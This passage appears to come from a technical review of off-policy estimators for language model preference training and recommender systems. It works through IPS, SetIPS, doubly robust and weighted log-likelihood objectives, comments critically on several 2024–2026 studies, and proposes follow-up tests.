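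Their direct method fits a Plackett-Luce model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. Their IPS estimator weights each ordered list by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. They also propose SetIPS, which weights unordered sets, because the person's preferences don't depend on the order in which the model drew the responses. For the equal-shares policy and K = 2, the list "A, then C" has a weight of 1.4 and "C, then A" a weight of 4.5, while the set of A and C has a weight of 2.2. If K = L, every list contains all the responses, so the set weights are exactly 1 whatever the logging policy.

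SetIPS is slightly biased when K is smaller than L, despite the proof in the paper. It assumes that, given the set, the probability that C came first equals C's share of the items' combined probability. For A and C under the logging policy, that share is 0.05/0.75, or 0.07, but drawing without replacement gives 0.24. Using the correct conditional probability would fix the bias.

The definition of value is a more serious limitation, because all K responses come from the policy under evaluation. A policy that gives every response the same probability scores 1/K, however good or bad the responses are. For small K, the value mostly measures whether the policy's probabilities rank its own responses as people would.

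In simulations with seven responses and 3,000 logged lists, the doubly robust version of SetIPS was the most accurate, and plain IPS was the least accurate when K = L. Adding noise to the reward model's features made the direct method less accurate than the IPS estimators, but the doubly robust estimators were less affected.

The language model test used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from popular models. Bhargava and colleagues treated Phi-3 as the logging policy, although other models had written the responses, and evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. SetIPS had the smallest errors for K above 2, and plain IPS had the largest for every K. The direct method did well for K = 2 because most true values were close to 0.5, so even a constant guess of 0.5 would have been nearly right.

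### Random assignment and causal preference optimization

In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) work with single texts and numerical responses, the same format as a recommender log. They are concerned about confounding. For example, people who like hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly, so a model trained on their ratings may learn that readers in general approve of it. Randomly assigning texts to readers removes this problem.

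Causal preference optimization (CPO, unrelated to contrastive preference optimization, which has the same abbreviation) maximizes the IPS estimate on randomized data. Its doubly robust version, DR-CPO, estimates the reward-model term on texts from a fixed model. This avoids sampling from the model being trained but requires a second set of importance weights.

The propensities are known in principle. If each reader gets one text at random from a corpus of 10,000, every text in the corpus has a propensity of 1/10,000. But a language model spreads its probability over far more texts than any corpus contains, so nearly all of its output has a propensity of zero, which is an extreme case of deficient support. Lin and colleagues assume that the two distributions overlap and consider this assumption unlikely to cause problems in practice. In their experiments, they replaced the known propensities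 with the probabilities of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the corpus, arguing that estimated propensities can reduce variance. The substitution also gives texts outside the corpus a positive propensity, but the proof that relies on known propensities no longer applies.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, trained on two datasets. One contains comments from Reddit and Gab, labeled for hate speech. The other contains short arguments, scored by readers from 0 to 100, for supporting the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020. GPT-4 compared the outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. The baselines were the fine-tuned model before optimization and an offline version of RLHF that uses only the reward-model term. Each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points.

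| Comparison | Hate speech (%) | Hong Kong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning only | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| CPO against offline RLHF | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning only | 52.4 | 47.7 |
| DR-CPO against offline RLHF | 56.0 | 48.2 |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8 | 44.1 |

The gains are small, and on the Hong Kong data the doubly robust method did worse than no optimization. Lin and colleagues blame the reward model, a linear regression on word categories that predicted the scores poorly. GPT-4 is also a noisy judge. Its agreement with human annotators on this dataset was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22), but the annotators agreed with one another no better.

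To test double robustness, Lin and colleagues trained the reward model on Hong Kong scores with the sign flipped. This made offline RLHF worse, and the version trained with correct scores beat it 54.6% of the time. The same change improved DR-CPO, whose correct-score version won only 45.6% of the time. Flipping the scores should not have affected a robust method, and they do not explain the improvement.

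Propensity overfitting may explain this. If training used the scores unchanged, they were all positive, and a correct reward model would lead DR-CPO to make every text from the fixed model more likely. The fixed model was the original Llama 2, whose texts need not concern Hong Kong. With flipped scores, the method would make those texts less likely, while the correction term, now about twice each reader's score, would make all the logged arguments more likely. The resulting model would imitate the corpus more closely. Subtracting the average score from every outcome before training would test this explanation.

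### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the estimator to pairs. Their target is the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the policy that wrote the data. Let ĝ(a,b) be a preference model's estimate of the probability that people prefer a to b, and let z be 1 if the labeler chose the first response of a pair and 0 otherwise. Each pair contributes

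½ · Σ_a π(a|x) · ( ĝ(a,a₁) + ĝ(a,a₂) ) + ½ · (w₁ − w₂) · ( z − ĝ(a₁,a₂) )

The second term is the correction. An unexpected win for the first response counts in favor of the new policy only if the policy has raised that response's probability by a larger factor than the second response's. If both weights are 52, or both are 0.018, the label adds nothing to the estimate. The preference model doesn't have to follow Bradley-Terry, so the estimator can handle cyclic preferences.

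Their algorithm, DRPO, maximizes this estimate minus a KL penalty. When Bradley-Terry does hold, they bound each method's shortfall in expected reward. Apart from terms that depend on β and the amount of data, the bound for PPO grows with the error in the reward model, the bound for DPO with the error in the assumed logging policy, and the bound for DRPO with the product of the two. These are upper limits, and DPO can do better than its bound because it doesn't use its probability ratios as weights. The DRPO bound also assumes a fixed limit on the importance weights of every policy the model can represent, which is the same as assuming all-policy coverage.

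The first experiment used true propensities. A 125-million-parameter model wrote movie reviews, a sentiment classifier labeled the pairs, and the task was to estimate how often a DPO-trained policy would beat the original model. The true rate was 0.681. Xu and colleagues replaced the preference model with random numbers, the logging policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Across 500 simulations, the estimate remained accurate when only one was replaced. When both were replaced, the error was much larger and hardly shrank as the sample grew beyond 800 pairs.

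In the training experiments, Xu and colleagues had to assume propensities. For Reddit summaries, they used an outside SFT model trained on a different dataset, and DRPO clearly beat DPO and PPO, as judged by GPT-4o mini. For dialogue, they trained their own SFT model. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly tied with DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best.

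DRPO also clips the importance weights, so correct propensities no longer guarantee an unbiased estimate. For the policy that always shows C, a cap of 10 has the same effect as using a propensity of 0.10, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.80 instead of 0.90. This is still much closer than the capped IPS estimate of 0.45, but only because the reward model was fairly good.

### Learning which prompt to use

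*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao et al., 2025) has the setup closest to a recommender. The language model stays fixed, and a small policy chooses which of many candidate prompts to give it for each user. The model then writes a sentence, such as a movie description, and the user either clicks or doesn't. The action is the prompt rather than the response, so the operator knows the logging policy and can record the actual propensities.

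With many prompts, the weights are still large. If the logging policy chose evenly among 1,000 prompts, a policy that always uses one of them gives its records a weight of 1,000. Kiyohara and colleagues reduce this by comparing sentences instead of prompts. Their method, called direct sentence off-policy gradient (DSO), uses

(1/n) · Σ_i ( π(N_i|x_i) / μ(N_i|x_i) ) · r_i · ∇log π(N_i|x_i)

where N_i is a neighborhood of sentences similar to the logged one, and π(N_i|x_i) is the probability of producing a sentence in it. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts reliably lead to sentences in the same neighborhood, the weight drops from 1,000 to 10. The cost is some bias whenever similar sentences earn different rewards.

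The neighborhood's probability under the old system isn't in the log. Developers still have the old prompt policy and the fixed model, so they can estimate this probability by sampling new sentences from that system and averaging their similarity to the logged sentence. Kiyohara and colleagues report a fivefold increase in performance in their test with a full language model, which used a simulated benchmark built from MovieLens data.

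The studies differ mainly in where their propensities come from:

| Study and test | Action | Propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues, simulations | One of seven responses | True |
| Bhargava and colleagues, Nectar | One of seven responses | Assumed, from Phi-3 |
| Lin and colleagues | A whole text | Known by design, but replaced by a fitted model |
| Xu and colleagues, movie reviews | A whole review | True, except where deliberately wrong |
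| Xu and colleagues, summaries and dialogue | A whole response | Assumed, from an SFT model |
| Kiyohara and colleagues | A prompt | Known for prompts, estimated for sentences |

### Weighted log-likelihood in large catalogues

Recommender researchers have found advantages in objectives that resemble those used to fine-tune language models. Aouali and Sakhi (2026) argue in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* that IPS and its refinements fail in large catalogues because gradient ascent can't find the policies that maximize them. They prove that with K actions, training can stall for a number of steps proportional to K, and that the number of poor local maxima can grow exponentially with K.

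The cause is that IPS multiplies each record's gradient by the policy's current probability of the logged action. Suppose training on the three-item log has reached a policy that gives B a probability of 0.98 and A and C 0.01 each. With unlimited data, the gradient for C's score is

π(C) · (r(C) − V(π)) = 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.602) = 0.003

C is the best item, but the policy hardly moves toward it because it hardly ever chooses it.

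The alternative is a policy-weighted log-likelihood,

U(π) = (1/n) · Σ_i g(r_i, p_i) · log π(a_i|x_i)

where g is a positive weight that depends on the reward and the propensity. With g = r/p, the gradient for C's score at the same policy is 0.9 − 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.88, almost 300 times larger. For softmax policies with linear scores, this objective is concave, so it has no local maxima other than the global one.

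For a language model, this objective is SFT with a separate weight for each response. Setting g = r gives the reward-weighted likelihood, which can be computed without propensities. Setting g = r/max(p, τ) largely removes the bias toward actions that are common in the log. The trained policy's most probable action is then the one that would always be chosen by a policy maximizing the IPS estimate with the same propensity floor.

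Setting g = exp(r/β) comes close to RLHF. If every action always earned its average reward, the ideal policy would be exactly the KL-regularized solution with the logging policy as the reference. But the same action is sometimes clicked and sometimes not, and at β = 0.1 a click has a weight of about 22,000 and a missed click a weight of 1. The solution is therefore nearly the same as with g = r and stays much closer to the logging policy than RLHF's solution does.

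Aouali and Sakhi tested both families on MovieLens (60,000 items), Twitch (200,000) and GoodReads (1 million), with different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. Small changes in these settings could make the IPS-based methods collapse. The weighted log-likelihoods did well in every setting and learned better policies on all three datasets, although they are useless for estimating a policy's value.

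### Clipped objectives for safe ranking

Recommender research has also adopted PPO's clipping. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) introduced proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO) for systems that learn rankings from clicks. Gupta's doctoral thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), collects this line of work. An earlier method from the same group penalized the average squared ratio of new to old exposure, where an item's exposure is the chance that a user looks at it. This average is a coverage coefficient for rankings. The method's guarantee relies on a model of how users examine a list.

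PRPO clips the exposure ratio instead. For an item with a positive estimated reward, the objective stops improving once the item's exposure has risen by a set factor. For an item with a negative estimate, it stops improving once exposure has fallen by a set factor. For example, with an upper limit of 2, if 25% of users used to see an item, raising its exposure beyond 50% doesn't improve the objective further. The best policy under this objective therefore stays close to the current ranking, which limits how much worse it can be even if the click model is completely wrong. In the group's simulations, PRPO remained safe when clicks were adversarial.

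PRPO compares new rankings with a fixed ranking that the company already trusts, whereas PPO's starting point changes with every batch. In that respect, PRPO is closer to the KL penalty toward an SFT model.

### Better estimates or easier optimization

Two of Aouali and Sakhi's comparisons support optimization as the explanation. POTEC and OffCEM are IPS-based methods that group similar items and have the same ideal policy given unlimited data. POTEC, which learns only which group to choose and uses a fixed reward model to choose within the group, did consistently better. Exponential smoothing, which raises propensities to a power below 1, estimated values less accurately than a method based on groups of items but produced better policies.

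Neither comparison rules out a statistical explanation. POTEC has fewer choices to learn, so it is less prone to propensity overfitting, and a weighted log-likelihood keeps the policy close to the logged data. Computing the IPS estimate of a policy trained by weighted log-likelihood on the training log could separate the explanations. If this estimate is higher than that of the policy trained on IPS, gradient ascent missed a better solution to the IPS objective. If it is lower, the IPS-trained policy has overfit, because it has a higher estimate but is a worse policy.

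The newest evidence is a doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026), which includes the same study as a chapter and so isn't an independent replication. Results in another chapter are more favorable to estimation, because a reward model that shares information among actions beat standard ones by a margin that widened as the number of actions grew.

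For a language model training on data it wrote itself, the optimization problem is milder at the start, because every importance weight begins at 1 and no logged response has a negligible gradient. DPO avoids the problem in another way when the policy is a softmax with linear scores. The normalizing sums cancel in log π(a_w|x) − log π(a_l|x), so the loss becomes an ordinary logistic regression, which is convex. Bhargava and colleagues trained policies of this kind on their estimators, and DPO was among the best methods in all three of their test problems. Their doubly robust estimator for sets came second, although, unlike DPO, it is designed to predict a policy's value.

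Better estimators therefore help most clearly in evaluation, where the review experiment with true propensities directly supports the theory. Their benefit in training is harder to judge because DRPO differs from DPO in using a preference model, fresh samples and the doubly robust correction. Any of these could explain its advantage on summaries. Running DRPO without the correction term, but with the same preference model, samples and KL penalty, would measure the estimator's contribution.
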